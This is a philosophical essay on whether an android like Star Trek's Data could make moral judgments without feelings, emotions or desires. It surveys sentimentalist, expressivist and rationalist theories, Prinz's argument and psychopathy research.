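The blind woman's device works because an instrument can measure the frequency of light. It is less clear what a detector of cruelty would measure. John McDowell, whose argument Koons quotes at length and criticises, thinks there may be nothing suitable. If one act is cruel and another is not, they must differ in some other respect, such as what the agent did or how the victim was affected. Philosophers say that cruelty supervenes on such facts. McDowell points out that cruel acts need not therefore all share a feature that someone could describe without using the concept of cruelty. A boy pulls the wings off a fly. A girl invites every child in her class but one to a party. A man tells his dying brother, truthfully, that their mother never liked him. A list of the movements, sounds and injuries involved would look random, and however long it grew, an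 outsider could not use it to work out which act to add next.

The acts people call cruel may have nothing in common that can be described without moral terms. Philosophers call such a collection "shapeless". McDowell concludes that people cannot first learn which acts are cruel and then adopt or reject the community's attitude to them. They need some understanding of that attitude to see why the acts belong together. Koons takes the argument to imply that a being must share human emotions to follow human moral concepts. If so, Data, who lacks those emotions, could not follow those concepts.

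Koons accepts that the collection may be shapeless, but he denies that this shows anything about emotion. It shows only that one needs the concept of cruelty to pick out cruel acts. He draws a comparison with the concept of belief. Endlessly varied machines might all count as believing that it is raining and have nothing else in common, yet nobody thinks that recognising beliefs takes a special emotion. He adds that some people apply moral concepts without sharing the concerns behind them, such as successful swindlers and a murderer who knew that killing was wrong and did not care. He also borrows from Gopal Sreenivasan the example of an imaginary tribe that calls some people "plonk", a word that expresses pride in the tribe's superiority and implies that a plonk person matters no more than an animal. A visitor who rejects all of this can still learn to use the word, as long as she finds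 out what the tribe is proud of.

Unlike Data, the swindlers and visitors in these examples have emotions of their own, which they can use to work out other people's. But McDowell's claim is narrower than Koons makes it. In the passage Koons quotes, McDowell sees no difficulty in following a community's concept without sharing its admiration. He doubts that anyone could do so "without even embarking on an attempt to make sense of their admiration". Data makes that attempt, and regularly asks his colleagues to explain their jokes and quarrels. McDowell's argument therefore rules out defining cruelty by movements and injuries, but leaves open whether someone without emotions can make sense of other people's.

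Data might be able to tell what people call "cruel" without having moral feelings, by using a model of what people care about. A device can identify yellow in a similar way. A mixture of red and green light looks yellow to humans, but a device that reads only frequencies will find no yellow light in it. To make the device display "yellow" for both this mixture and pure yellow light, an engineer has to build in a model of the human eye. The device then labels both correctly, although it sees nothing.

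### Rule-followers and learners

Semler reports Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's argument that robots cannot replicate moral judgment even in principle, because nobody can codify morality as a set of rules and so nobody can program moral deliberation. For example, the rule "keep your promises" needs an exception for someone who passes a drowning child on the way to a promised lunch, but not for someone who passes a cinema showing a good film. However many exceptions programmers added, deciding whether a new case fell under one would still take the judgment that the rules were meant to replace.

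Semler replies that this problem, if it is one, concerns how people program machines, not consciousness. A being that feels nothing could deliberate much as humans do, only without the experience, rather than follow a moral rulebook. Programmers can also write a procedure for learning from examples without writing any moral rules. The codifiability argument therefore counts against Data only if his ethical subroutines are a fixed list of rules. A system that learns from examples may pick up a pattern that no one has managed to state, as children do and as language models seem to.

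McDowell's argument also raises a problem for some learners. Any list of cruel acts can be continued in endlessly many ways, and a learner will continue it as humans do only if it finds the same acts similar. If its examples record only movements and injuries, it may associate cruelty with screaming and overlook a cruel letter. It is more likely to match human judgments if the examples describe what people wanted, expected and minded, since those descriptions already reflect human concerns. It would still depend on other people's feelings, though, because somebody had to decide that the acts in the examples were cruel.

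Another worry is that robots without emotions would be "psychopathic", because they would follow moral rules without any regard for the people the rules protect. Such a robot might be rigid or indifferent. Learning can make it less rigid, but even a system that learns to recognise cruelty very well can still be indifferent to it. One proposal is to build robots that learn to appear emotional, on the grounds that people also have to rely on appearances when they judge one another's emotions. That might make a robot easier to live with, but it has no bearing on whether the robot understands what it is doing.

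### Treating a fact as a moral reason

According to Semler, a moral agent must respond to moral reasons as well as classify acts correctly. It must notice the facts that matter morally, count them for or against an act, and be able to decide differently when the facts differ. In her example, Aleks can take a short way home that would injure a bystander or a longer way that would injure nobody. If he sees that the bystander would get hurt but does not count this against the short way, he has noticed a morally important fact without treating it as a reason.

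Data appears to do all of this for the exocomps. He stops blocking the transporter once they are given a choice. This suggests he objected to their lack of choice and was not following a fixed instruction to keep them away from danger.

If Data has no functional emotions, the difficulty is noticing morally important facts without sympathy to pick them out. Semler argues that an agent can get this information in several ways, and that getting it is what matters. Someone can tell Data that a person is in pain, or he can recognise pain from its effects on the nervous system. He can also keep in mind a description of what counts as a rights violation and compare each situation with it. Semler concedes that a being without consciousness might have to be better at these methods than humans are, to make up for what it lacks, and that humans who lost their feelings might recognise moral situations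 too slowly to help. Data thinks quickly enough that speed would not be much of a problem for him. Knowing which of many descriptions to check first is harder, and Semler does not explain how Data would do it.

### A dead colleague's letters

An agent could take moral reasons from a rulebook, give each its listed weight and act on the total without understanding any of them. Semler uses an account by the philosopher Alison Hills to say what such an agent would lack. Hills lists six abilities that someone needs to understand why something is so. Suppose an officer dies on duty and Data, while clearing her quarters, finds letters she wrote to her sister but never sent. A bored shipmate suggests reading them. Reading them would be wrong, roughly because she wrote them for one reader and never gave anyone else permission. The officer cannot suffer from it and her sister may never find out, so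 a simple rule against causing pain would not give Data the answer.

Hills first requires Data to be able to follow the explanation when somebody else gives it, and then to put it in his own words. He might say that people are entitled to choose who learns certain things about them, and that the officer had made her choice. He must also be able to draw the conclusion from the explanation. If Picard tells him only whom the letters were for and that nobody else had permission to read them, he should conclude that reading them would be wrong, or at least probably wrong.

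Next he has to do the same with a similar case. If somebody poisoned the officer and the letters may identify the poisoner, an investigator may read as much of them as the investigation requires. La Forge's search through Data's desk is another such case. La Forge thought he was sorting out a dead friend's belongings, which is different from prying.

The last two abilities work backwards, from the verdict to the explanation. If Data is told only that it would be wrong to read the letters, he must pick out the lack of permission as the reason from among other facts, such as the age of the paper and the shipmate's rank. He must also be able to explain the verdict in a related case. If he hears that a nurse did wrong by repeating what a patient said under anaesthetic, he should see that it was wrong because the patient had not chosen to tell anybody.

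Semler thinks none of these abilities requires consciousness, since they all consist of reasoning and applying concepts. None of them obviously requires functional emotions either, if Data knows enough about people. Data's argument from his own case to that of the exocomps suggests that he can already reason in this way. The philosopher Paulina Sliwa objects that accounts like this one confuse understanding with the ability to express it, since people sometimes know that an act is wrong but cannot say why. She thinks emotional experience gives people a fuller idea of what makes an act wrong, but is only one of several ways to understand this.

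### What might still be missing

Blaiklock quotes Deonna and Teroni, who suggest that a creature without any emotional experience would not understand "the point of our evaluative practices". He agrees, with qualifications. He grants that Data could understand evaluative concepts theoretically, apply them correctly and even know that indignation is appropriate when someone reads a dead woman's letters. But Data would not understand why it is appropriate. Blaiklock argues that he would first have to understand what it is like to value something, which involves being emotionally vulnerable to what happens to it.

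Peter Goldie argued that a woman who knows that thin ice is dangerous, but has never been afraid, learns something new about danger when she first feels fear. Blaiklock replies that people can sometimes reach this understanding without having felt the emotion in question, by using their imagination and building on other emotions they have had. For example, someone who has never grieved can imagine losing a person she loves, but a being that has never had any emotion has no earlier feelings to build on.

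Carissa Véliz, whom Semler quotes, similarly holds that moral agents need some sense of what pleasure and pain are, though they need not have felt every kind of pain. Semler responds with cases in which personal experience seems to contribute little. A woman who has sometimes been sad should not assume that she understands depression. People understand why it is wrong to hurt an octopus, although they cannot imagine what it is like to be one. These cases support the view that moral understanding does not require the particular experience in question, but everyone in them feels something, so they do not show that someone with no experience at all could have it. Semler admits that her claim about a being without any consciousness is partly speculative.

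If the shipmate wants further reasons, Data can give as many as anyone else. He can say that people write more honestly when they can trust others not to look, and that the dead woman had relied on that trust. His explanations eventually end, as human explanations do. If the shipmate wants Data to find indignation natural, Data cannot, but it isn't obvious that a moral judge has to. A woman who has never felt an urge to gamble may find a gambler's excitement baffling and still fully understand why it is wrong of him to bet the rent.

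Blaiklock would answer that the woman values other things, so she knows what it is to have something at stake. This is true, but it shows how much his argument depends on the claim that valuing is emotional. If valuing something means having lasting desires and plans about it, then Data values the exocomps' lives even without emotions, and he has a basis for understanding what it is to have something at stake. A Data without desires could have all six of Hills's abilities and still have no example in his own life of anything mattering to anyone. Koons seems to think that even desires would not be enough for moral agency. He agrees with McDowell that a moral agent needs some emotions, though perhaps not human ones. But he mostly asserts this, and his argument about concepts does not rely on it.

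### Emotion as evidence and as a source of error

Data also needs grounds for his starting points, such as the assumption that the dead officer's wishes count at all. *Taking the Perceptual Analogy Seriously* describes a view it calls sentimental perceptualism, which holds that those grounds ultimately come from emotion. It gives the example of someone who feels indignant when she sees a carer punish a toddler harshly. The punishment then seems unjust to her, much as a cat seems to be on the mat when she sees it there, and in both cases she has a reason to believe that things are as they seem. May and Kumar note that such views appeal to sentimentalists, who can say that moral knowledge requires only the right emotional responses.

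Hutton (2025) thinks that emotions can give us moral knowledge, but *Unreliable emotions and ethical knowledge* describes how often they mislead us. Someone who grew up in a homophobic society may feel indignant when two men kiss in public. Hangovers and irritating noises seem to make people quicker to condemn. Hutton cites a meta-analysis in which disgusting smells and tastes had a small to medium effect on moral judgments, though he warns that much of this evidence is provisional because many findings in social psychology have failed to replicate.

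András Szigeti argues that emotions are heuristics, or mental shortcuts, which work well only in familiar situations. Guilt is most reliable when one person visibly harms another. Millions of people who each add a little to air pollution usually feel no guilt, yet what they do together may be just as wrong. Szigeti thinks they have to step back from their emotions to see this. People also overrule emotions they do have, as when someone in a safety harness is terrified of falling even though she knows she will not fall. If she can overrule her fear, he argues, it is hard to see how emotions could be the highest authority on questions of value.

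*Taking the Perceptual Analogy Seriously* answers that people overrule their eyes in the same way. In a well-known illusion, two equal lines look unequal, and a person who measures them uses perception to correct perception. Similarly, people may correct an emotion using beliefs that rest on other emotions. On the pollution example, the paper replies that physicists know about protons through things they can see, although nobody sees a proton. People might know from emotion what is good or bad for a person, know from grasping the concept of morality alone that it requires them to promote others' welfare, and infer that polluting is wrong. Hutton adds that someone with unreliable emotions can still form reliable beliefs if she learns to notice when an emotion is probably misleading her and suspends judgment in those cases.

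These replies make a good case that emotions can be evidence despite their errors. They give much less reason to think that all evidence about value comes from emotions, which would put Data at a disadvantage. *Taking the Perceptual Analogy Seriously* mostly shows that a perceptualist can consistently hold this view. A rationalist can accept every example and still hold that reasoning supplies the starting points.

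Even if perceptualism is true, Data can still learn about right and wrong from the testimony of people who feel. A hangover will never make him condemn anybody, but he could absorb his teachers' prejudices. In the homophobic society, everyone would tell him that the two men were doing wrong. A human classmate might begin to doubt this after falling in love with another man, but Data would have to notice that nobody can name a victim, or that the same people smile at other couples. He is good at this kind of reasoning, and with the exocomps it took him further than his colleagues' feelings took them. A perceptualist will say that Data's premise, that living beings matter, came from people with emotions. That may be how he learned it, but it doesn't follow that only emotion could justify it.

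Some philosophers also see a lack of certain emotions as an advantage. Ronald Arkin, whose work Semler cites, claims that unmanned weapons might behave more ethically than soldiers because they would not act from fear or frustration. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that calling an act wrong means saying how an ideal observer would react to it. His observer knows all the non-moral facts, imagines them vividly, has no personal interest in the outcome, and is consistent and dispassionate, but is otherwise normal. This observer sounds rather like Data, but Firth used "dispassionate" to mean only that the observer is free of jealousy, personal hatred and similar emotions directed at particular individuals. He did not rule out that the observer's moral reaction is itself a kind of feeling.

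On Firth's theory, Data can make moral judgments without being an ideal observer. He only has to form beliefs about how an ideal observer would react, as a chess commentator can say what a grandmaster would play. His knowledge and lack of personal grudges should help him get the answer right. He is more likely to go wrong about what the observer imagines, if vividly imagining the dead officer's humiliation means feeling some of it.

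## Whether a moral judgment is itself an emotion

Even if Data understands what wrongness is and has good grounds for thinking that Fajo did wrong when he killed Varria, he still has to judge that it was wrong. Philosophers disagree about what sort of mental state such a judgment is. Whether Data can make it depends on which theory is right and on whether he lacks feelings (but still has functional emotions), lacks emotions (but still has desires), or lacks desires.

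### Feelings and bodily emotions

In 1936 the philosopher A. J. Ayer described moral disapproval as a special "ethical feeling". If he was right, no version of Data can disapprove of anything. But Kauppinen (2009), in *A Sentimentalist Solution to the Moral Attitude Problem*, denies that any one feeling is present whenever somebody sincerely judges an act wrong. A magistrate sentencing her fortieth shoplifter of the month and a daughter discovering that her father has a second family both think that somebody has done wrong, but it is hard to name a feeling they share. Ayer's requirement would rule out many people's moral judgments as well as Data's.

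Jesse Prinz instead identifies moral judgments with ordinary emotions. On his view, a person who disapproves of killing has a lasting disposition, which he calls a sentiment, to feel angry when others kill and guilty if she kills someone herself. When a particular killing triggers this disposition, the resulting emotion is her moral judgment. If Picard gets angry as he thinks about Varria's death, his anger is his judgment that Fajo did wrong.

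Whether Data could have such an emotion depends on what emotions are. Ramirez (2013), in *Critical review*, explains that Prinz takes an emotion to be a perception of a bodily change, which represents whatever it has the function of detecting. Sadness, for example, might detect loss. A smoke detector's beep represents smoke in the same way, and neither involves thought. Data's maker could have designed his body to change in some way whenever one person harms another, and added a sensor to register the change. Data could then have Prinz's kind of anger without feelings if registering the change is enough, but not if he has to be conscious of it.

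Ramirez doubts that emotions are as simple as smoke detectors, which respond to any smoke, because people are not saddened by every loss, such as that of a nickel. Prinz answers that each emotion has a "calibration file" of information about what should trigger it, which is not part of the emotion itself. The same bodily state can then be anger or indignation, depending on whether ideas about injustice set it off. Ramirez replies that only the files now distinguish the two. If so, the moral part of indignation is information, which Data could have without the bodily state. Prinz would still say that without the bodily state there is no emotion and so no moral judgment.

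### Desires about desires

Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard are expressivists, who hold that moral sentences get their meaning from attitudes other than belief, such as disapproval. They define these attitudes by their function in a person's mind rather than by how it feels to have them.

Blackburn starts with simple preferences, such as a preference for tea. We want other people to share some of our preferences, and for some of these we turn against people who don't, and may even turn against anyone who tolerates such people. We also want to keep these preferences ourselves. Data doesn't want anyone to send the exocomps to their deaths without asking them, he wants Riker to share this preference, and he opposes Riker when he doesn't. If Data would also resist being reprogrammed to stop caring, he meets all of Blackburn's conditions without needing emotion for any of them. Björnsson and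 McPherson, in *Moral Attitudes for Non-Cognitivists*, quote Blackburn as allowing that an ethic may show itself in "colourless administrative controls on conduct" instead of anger. Only a version of Data without desires fails to meet the conditions, since he has no preferences to start from.

But an opera critic might pass the same test. Alexander Miller points out that someone can dislike Wagner's music, approve of her own dislike and resist giving it up without thinking the music immoral. Demanding that others share her attitude would not make it a moral one either. A person who thinks murder wrong wants others to disapprove of it morally, and would not be satisfied if they merely found it ugly. Blackburn can't add "morally" to his account, because moral disapproval is what he is trying to explain. So Data's layers of desire do not by themselves show that he judges the plan wrong.

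### Gibbard's norms for guilt and resentment

Gibbard distinguishes moral disapproval from other kinds by connecting it with guilt and resentment. On his account, to judge that Fajo's killing of Varria was wrong is to think it rational for Fajo to feel guilty and for others to resent him, unless he had an excuse such as ignorance. To think a feeling rational is to accept norms that permit or require it. Accepting a norm is a tendency to act and feel as the norm directs and to defend it when people discuss what to do, rather than a belief. Gibbard thinks humans evolved this state because it let them coordinate by talking. In later work he describes it as a kind of planning. Someone who judges the killing wrong plans to resent Fajo, and plans to feel guilty for the hypothetical case of being Fajo.

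On this theory, someone making a moral judgment need not feel resentment at the time. A juror can calmly conclude that a defendant deserves everyone's resentment. Whether someone could accept norms for emotions he never has is less obvious, but people seem to accept other norms for things they never do. A woman who uses a wheelchair can accept that people should stand when the judge enters the courtroom. She has never stood for a judge, but she nudges her nephew when he stays in his seat, and she would stand if she could. Data could likewise hold that Fajo ought to feel guilty, tell him so in the brig, and take the side of crew members who resent him.

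*Star Trek Generations* provides a little evidence that Data would also feel as the norm directs if he could, since he is full of regret about La Forge once the chip lets him feel it. But without emotions Data lacks the whole capacity that the norm is about, whereas the woman lacks only the use of her legs, so it is a stretch to say that he has a tendency to feel guilt.

The version of Gibbard's theory that uses plans is easier to apply to Data in one respect, because people can plan for situations that will never arise. Data can plan to feel guilty in the event of being Fajo, since Fajo is able to feel guilt. It is harder to apply when Data responds as himself, because he can't plan to resent Fajo any more than a man can plan to hold his breath for a week. His own acts raise the same difficulty. If he thinks it would be wrong to shoot Fajo, he should accept a norm that requires him to feel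 guilty afterwards, but he can't feel guilt. The best solution is to read the norm as applying to anyone capable of the emotion, as the courtroom norm applies to anyone capable of standing. Gibbard's theory then probably allows Data to make moral judgments even if he has no emotions. The case is easier if he lacks only feelings, because Gibbard treats guilt as a "syndrome" of tendencies to react, and functional guilt might qualify.

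If Data had no desires, he could list the norms that humans accept, but he would have no tendency to follow or defend them, so he would not count as making moral judgments under Gibbard's theory.

Shaun Nichols argues that young children make moral judgments before they have the concept of guilt. Björnsson and McPherson report Gibbard's suggestion that these children's concepts are only "near-moral". If so, the theory has the odd consequence that a four-year-old who is furious that someone hit her brother would be further from making a moral judgment than an android who has never been angry.

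### The dismissed housekeeper

Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson criticised Gibbard's account in 1994. Kauppinen discusses one of their cases, in which parents dismiss their foreign housekeeper because his presence makes the children unhappy. It makes sense for the parents to feel guilty, especially because they gave in to their children's bigotry. They may still think that dismissing him was right, all things considered. If so, they think guilt makes sense without thinking that they acted wrongly.

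Kauppinen also imagines a Bill Clinton who, after the Lewinsky affair, thinks he should feel guilty because guilt would help him apologise sincerely and repair his family. Privately, though, he is convinced that the affair was harmless, so he accepts the norm that calls for guilt for the wrong kind of reason.

The two cases show that accepting norms for guilt is not enough for judging an act wrong, for human judges as much as for Data. So Data could satisfy Gibbard's conditions without making a moral judgment. For example, he might accept a norm that requires guilt for lateness only because officers who feel guilty about lateness are punctual. Neither case shows, however, that a judge has to feel guilt.

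To find out whether Data thinks people ought to feel guilt because it is useful, we could ask him about a case in which it would do no good. Fajo might be locked up for life, so that his guilt would change nothing. If Data still says that Fajo ought to feel guilty because of what he did to Varria, then Data's reason is not that guilt is useful. Rodogno would object that being able to tell when guilt fits an act depends on having felt guilt. But the parents in the housekeeper case can feel very guilty and still have to decide whether they did wrong.

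### Societies without resentment

Gibbard's account may also be too narrow. Björnsson and McPherson, who develop an argument by David Merli, imagine a society with a word used much as we use "wrong", to criticise roughly the same acts, but associated with contempt and shame instead of resentment and guilt. We would presumably translate the word as "wrong" and think we could disagree with these people about morality. In another society they imagine, people who judge an act wrong plan to prevent it, often by telling the agent what he is about to do and asking him to consider how it will affect others. They do not plan to punish anyone. It seems that they too could disagree with us about what is wrong.

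Data behaves very much like this in "The Quality of Life". He locks the transporter, argues with Riker and offers to go himself, and he never seems to hold the plan against anyone. If the members of the second society make moral judgments, Data's lack of resentment does not seem to disqualify him from making them.

Björnsson and McPherson propose that a typical judgment of wrongness has five features. The judge is averse to the act, accepts that it is wrong instead of merely having that impression, and is ready to argue for the verdict. She bases it on harm, or on a breach of boundaries that cooperation depends on. She is also disposed to "social hostility", which ranges from withholding favours to violence. People who lack some of these features can still count as judging an act wrong, because moral discussion serves to bring people into line with one another, and it helps to include anyone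 whom argument might influence. If Data lacks emotions but has desires, he has the first four features and at least some of the behaviour that belongs to the fifth. If he has no desires, he is averse to nothing, which on this view is strong evidence that he doesn't think anything wrong.

This is a good explanation of why the crew would treat Data as someone with moral opinions, but it is weaker evidence that he has them. A habit of including borderline cases could be useful even when it is mistaken.

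### Rules and the emotions behind them

Many everyday moral judgments seem to involve no emotion, because people apply a rule. An accountant who finds a false invoice can conclude that a colleague has done wrong without feeling angry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nichols thinks people treat a rule as moral, and not merely as a convention, when it forbids a kind of act that upsets them anyway, such as making others suffer. On his view, a person can later apply the rule without feeling the emotion that made it moral. Similarly, Sophie de Grouchy wrote in 1798 that we obey general moral sentiments without thinking back to how we first formed them.

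If Data lacks only feelings, functional distress at suffering could still support his moral rules, but if he lacks emotions altogether, that support could come only from other people's emotions, if at all. Nichols thinks that rules which fit people's emotions are more likely to survive in a culture, so the rules Data learned from humans probably survived partly because of human distress. But Nichols's hypothesis is about the emotional reactions of those who treat the rule as moral, so other people's distress may not count in Data's case.

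Nichols is explaining how humans come to separate moral rules from conventional ones, and there may be other ways to do it. An android could ask whether an authority can remove the reason for a rule. The reason for driving on the left disappears if the government tells everyone to drive on the right, but an order from Riker wouldn't change the reason for not blowing up an exocomp, which is that it would be destroyed.

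### Sympathy in the history of a judgment

Kauppinen thinks disapproval is moral because of how it characteristically arises. In his example, Paul helps John move house and drags John's new television up the stairs, but when Paul moves, John stays at home to watch it. A bystander can come to disapprove of John by imagining herself in Paul's place, setting aside her prejudices but keeping the facts as she knows them. She uses her emotional system to simulate how any informed and unbiased person would react in that position, much as a parent imagines a film through a child's eyes to decide whether it is too frightening. The result is a sort of make-believe anger, which leads to real disapproval of John.

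People often judge without doing any of this, and Kauppinen accepts that hasty judgments and judgments by rule can still be moral judgments. But he thinks this depends on the judge sometimes taking these steps. He imagines Bob, who is outraged at everyone who beats him at bingo, calls them depraved, expects everyone to agree, and never considers anyone else's point of view. Bob's convictions are strong, but on this theory none of them is a moral judgment.

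If Data lacks only feelings, he could run the simulation on his functional emotions, but if he lacks emotions altogether, he has nothing to run it on. He could infer from his knowledge of psychology that an unbiased person in Paul's place would be angry, but simulation is supposed to replace that kind of inference. He may still qualify another way. In its final form, Kauppinen's theory also admits attitudes that someone gets by emulating people who do sympathise, as long as the attitudes play the same role in his mind. Kauppinen compares such judges to colour-blind people. Data has modelled himself on humans for years, and his opposition to Riker's plan works much as a human's would. He was the first on the Enterprise to reach his verdict about the exocomps, but he could have learned the practice of judging from humans without copying each verdict.

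A harder case for the theory is a cold Kantian who has never sympathised with anyone and concludes by reasoning alone that promise-breaking is wrong. Kauppinen suggests that she has missed the point of morality and makes a fetish of avoiding self-contradiction, or that she is drawing on sympathy without noticing. He admits that this leads to a wider dispute about pure practical reason, which he does not try to settle. The charge of fetishism wouldn't fit Data, because he is trying to keep the exocomps alive rather than to avoid contradicting himself.

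Björnsson and McPherson also question whether the history matters so much. They imagine people who reach their moral verdicts by identifying with everyone involved and weighing their preferences, without simulating any emotions. These people do seem to disagree with us about right and wrong. Unlike Data without emotions, they still get angry at wrongdoers, but he could use their method.

### Beliefs about emotions and plain beliefs

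Neo-sentimentalism is the view that a moral judgment is a belief about which emotions an act merits. It is close to Gibbard's account, except that someone who thinks Fajo's act shameful believes that it merits shame instead of accepting a norm for feeling shame. All three versions of Data could have such a belief.

John McDowell's version is more demanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that only people whose wills respond in the right way can fully see a situation as a virtuous person does. A faithful husband, for example, hardly sees the temptation of an affair as a reason at all, so he does not weigh it against his marriage. If Data has no desires, he has no will to respond, so McDowell would deny that he sees what the husband sees.

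Eggers prefers to say that moral judgments are beliefs about which overriding desires are justifiable. Other rationalists leave emotions and desires out of the content of the judgment and say that to judge an act wrong is to believe that it is wrong. On either view, any version of Data that has the necessary concepts can make a moral judgment.

Some philosophers divide moral thought into appearances, which are emotional, and judgments, which are beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn as an example. It appears to Huck that it would be wrong to reveal where Jim, an escaped slave, is hiding, although he believes that he ought to. On this view, Data would have judgments without appearances, so he could never have Huck's conflict between the two.

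The table sets out what follows for each version of Data, assuming that he has the concepts he needs.

| Theory | What the verdict is | Data without feelings | Data without emotions | Data without desires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ayer | A special ethical feeling | No | No | No |
| Prinz | An emotion that comes from a lasting sentiment | Only if an unfelt perception of bodily change is enough | No | No |
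| Blackburn | Desires about one's own and others' desires | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gibbard | Acceptance of norms for guilt and resentment | Yes | Probably | No |
| Björnsson and McPherson | A state with most of five typical features | Yes | Probably | Very doubtful |
| Nichols | Often the application of a rule that emotion backs | Yes | Only if others' emotions can back his rules | Only if others' emotions can back his rules |
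| Kauppinen | Disapproval that characteristically comes from impartial sympathy | Yes | Yes, if he emulates people who sympathise | No |
| Neo-sentimentalism | A belief that an emotion is merited | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not on McDowell's version |
| Plain belief | A belief that the act is wrong | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Prinz's argument

Only Ayer and Prinz clearly exclude a Data who has desires but no emotions. Since hardly anyone now defends Ayer's special feeling, a good deal depends on Prinz's argument, which Eggers sets out in steps:

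1. Emotions are necessary for moral judgment.
2. Emotions are sufficient for moral judgment.
3. If emotions are both necessary and sufficient for moral judgment, then moral judgments consist of emotions.
4. Therefore, moral judgments consist of emotions.

Prinz supports the first premise with studies of people who have emotional impairments and the second with experiments in which drinks or music changed people's verdicts. Eggers disputes both, but he also argues that the conclusion would not follow even if they were true. The weak premise is the third, which Prinz and Hanno Sauer leave unstated.

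A doorbell might ring when and only when someone presses the button, but the ringing does not consist of the pressing. Emotions could be related to moral judgments in the same way. Eggers also shows that by "sufficient" Prinz ends up meaning only that emotions can change a verdict together with other causes, not that anyone who has the emotion thereby makes the judgment. Prinz therefore can't treat the third premise as a truth of logic. He has to argue that the best explanation of the evidence is that moral judgments consist of emotions.

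Eggers finds several problems with that explanation. In Prinz's own experiments, disgust made people judge crimes against nature more harshly, anger made them judge crimes against persons more harshly, and happiness strengthened favourable judgments. If each sort of judgment consists of a different emotion, Prinz has to explain what makes them all moral judgments, and why anger at a stuck drawer isn't one.

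The experiments also treat the emotion as a cause of the judgment, not as the judgment itself. Prinz has a reasonable answer to this. An irritating noise might make someone angrier about a theft, and the judgment could be that anger, not the irritation at the noise. But this assumes that the judgment the noise affects is an emotion, when it could just as well be a belief.

Another problem is that the evidence for the two premises concerns different emotions. Researchers usually explain the supposed moral failings of psychopaths by a lack of empathy or compassion, whereas the experiments induce disgust, anger and happiness. Prinz can't solve this problem by saying that moral judgments consist of compassion, because he has argued that morality does not depend closely on empathy.

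The same findings also have a simpler explanation. Prinz says that people use their emotions as information in deciding whether something is wrong. A cook uses the taste of a soup to decide whether it needs salt, but her judgment that it does is not a taste. Eggers concludes that people may similarly use anger or disgust to form beliefs about which reactions are justified. Those beliefs would change when the emotions changed, and people with damaged emotions would form unusual beliefs.

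Prinz has another argument, which doesn't rely on the third premise. If someone believes that not everyone could adopt a killer's maxim, we can still ask whether she regards the killing as bad. Prinz thinks we can't ask this if she is outraged by it. The argument is persuasive about killing but less so about other cases. A man who grew up among strict teetotallers may feel disgust when his daughter orders wine, yet know that he doesn't think she is doing anything wrong. He lacks the acceptance that Björnsson and McPherson include in their list, and it is not obvious that an emotion could supply it.

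### What every possible judge needs

Even if Prinz is right about humans, his evidence may lack what philosophers call modal strength, because other possible judges do not always need what humans need.

Prinz replies that this is just an expression of faith until somebody produces a clear case of moral judgment without emotion. He asks what thought a dispassionate person could be having when she says that killing the innocent is bad. Philosophers have tried for centuries to derive basic moral values from reason without agreeing on a derivation. Prinz suggests that if an unusual case did turn up, we might do best to say that "moral judgment" has two meanings and keep his theory for the ordinary one.

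This is a fair reply about people, since a theory that explains all the known cases is better than the bare possibility of an exception. But it is much weaker against an android. A naturalist who studied birds, bats and insects might conclude that powered flight requires flapping wings, and could point out that animals with broken wings stop flying. Her theory would be the best explanation of everything she had seen, but it would not show that propellers can't work. Similarly, people who lose their emotions may lose their moral judgment because human brains use emotions to make moral judgments.

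Prinz could answer that moral judgment, like water, has the same make-up everywhere. The evidence about humans doesn't establish this, and his own theory of emotion gives some reason to doubt it. He thinks anger represents whatever it has the function of detecting. One smoke detector may use a beam of light and another a radioactive source, but both represent smoke. Similarly, a state of Data's that detected the same wrongs as anger does could represent them, even if it involved no perception of his body.

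There are at least two accounts of what a dispassionate judge would be thinking. Gibbard says she accepts norms for guilt and resentment, and neo-sentimentalists say she believes those emotions are merited. Both accounts have problems, but so does the claim that she must be angry.

Prinz could also make his conclusion true by definition. Every widow has been married, because we would not call her a widow otherwise, but it does not follow that she had to marry. If we use "moral judgment" only for states that include emotion, then Data makes no moral judgments, but we have learned only that we need another word for the state he is in.

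The suggestion that the term has two meanings makes it hard to explain how Data can disagree with humans. Data says that it is wrong to sacrifice the exocomps. Suppose Riker says that it isn't. If "wrong" expressed one kind of state in Riker and an unrelated kind in Data, they would be talking past each other, like two people arguing about whether the bank is steep when one means the building. But they seem to contradict each other. Prinz might say that they disagree only about what to do with the transporter, but they could still disagree years later, when the exocomps were gone and there was nothing left to decide.

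## Moral judgment in people with reduced emotion

Prinz and Sauer's evidence that moral judgment needs emotion comes from psychopaths, patients with damage to part of the frontal lobes, and patients with a dementia that blunts emotion. If these people cannot judge anything wrong, that is a reason to doubt that Data can, at least if he lacks functional emotions as well as feelings. But they all still say that acts are wrong, as Data does, so psychologists needed a test of whether someone who uses moral words is making moral judgments.

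### Swings and pyjamas

The best-known test grew out of a dispute about children. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg thought that until the age of about six, children call an act wrong only because they know that adults punish it. His student Elliot Turiel doubted this. From the 1970s, he and his colleagues told children short stories about acts such as pushing another child off a swing or wearing pyjamas to school. They asked whether the act was wrong, whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it or if it happened at another school, and why. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, most children gave systematically different answers about the two kinds of act by their fourth birthday. They said that pushing was wrong everywhere, even if the teacher allowed it, because it hurts, but that wearing pyjamas was fine if the school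 allowed it.

This procedure, the moral/conventional task, was a clear victory over Kohlberg, but it is less certain that it picks out moral judgments. Turiel took some of his criteria from philosophers who were trying to define morality but never agreed on how. Some rules also fit neither category well. *The Limits of Emotion in Moral Judgment* (May 2018) describes an experiment by Daniel Kelly and colleagues in which most participants thought it very bad to train soldiers by physically abusing them, but only if government policy prohibited it. For these participants, the wrongness of a harmful act depended on an authority. May also borrows Heidi Maibom's example of meetings where only the person holding the talking stick may speak. The chair could abolish the rule at any time, but until then many people would think it morally wrong to talk over whoever has the stick.

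People can also do badly on the task for reasons that have little to do with morality. For example, they have to imagine a society where everyone has agreed to allow pyjamas at work, and reason about whether wearing them there would be acceptable. Edward Royzman and colleagues found that people who scored low on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to say that wearing the pyjamas would still be wrong.

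### Offenders who condemned everything

Psychopaths are typically callous, manipulative and impulsive, and feel little guilt or remorse. In 1995 James Blair gave the task to ten psychopaths and ten other offenders, all charged with murder or manslaughter. The other offenders judged moral transgressions to be more serious, less permissible and less dependent on authority than conventional ones. The psychopaths made no significant distinction on any of the three measures.

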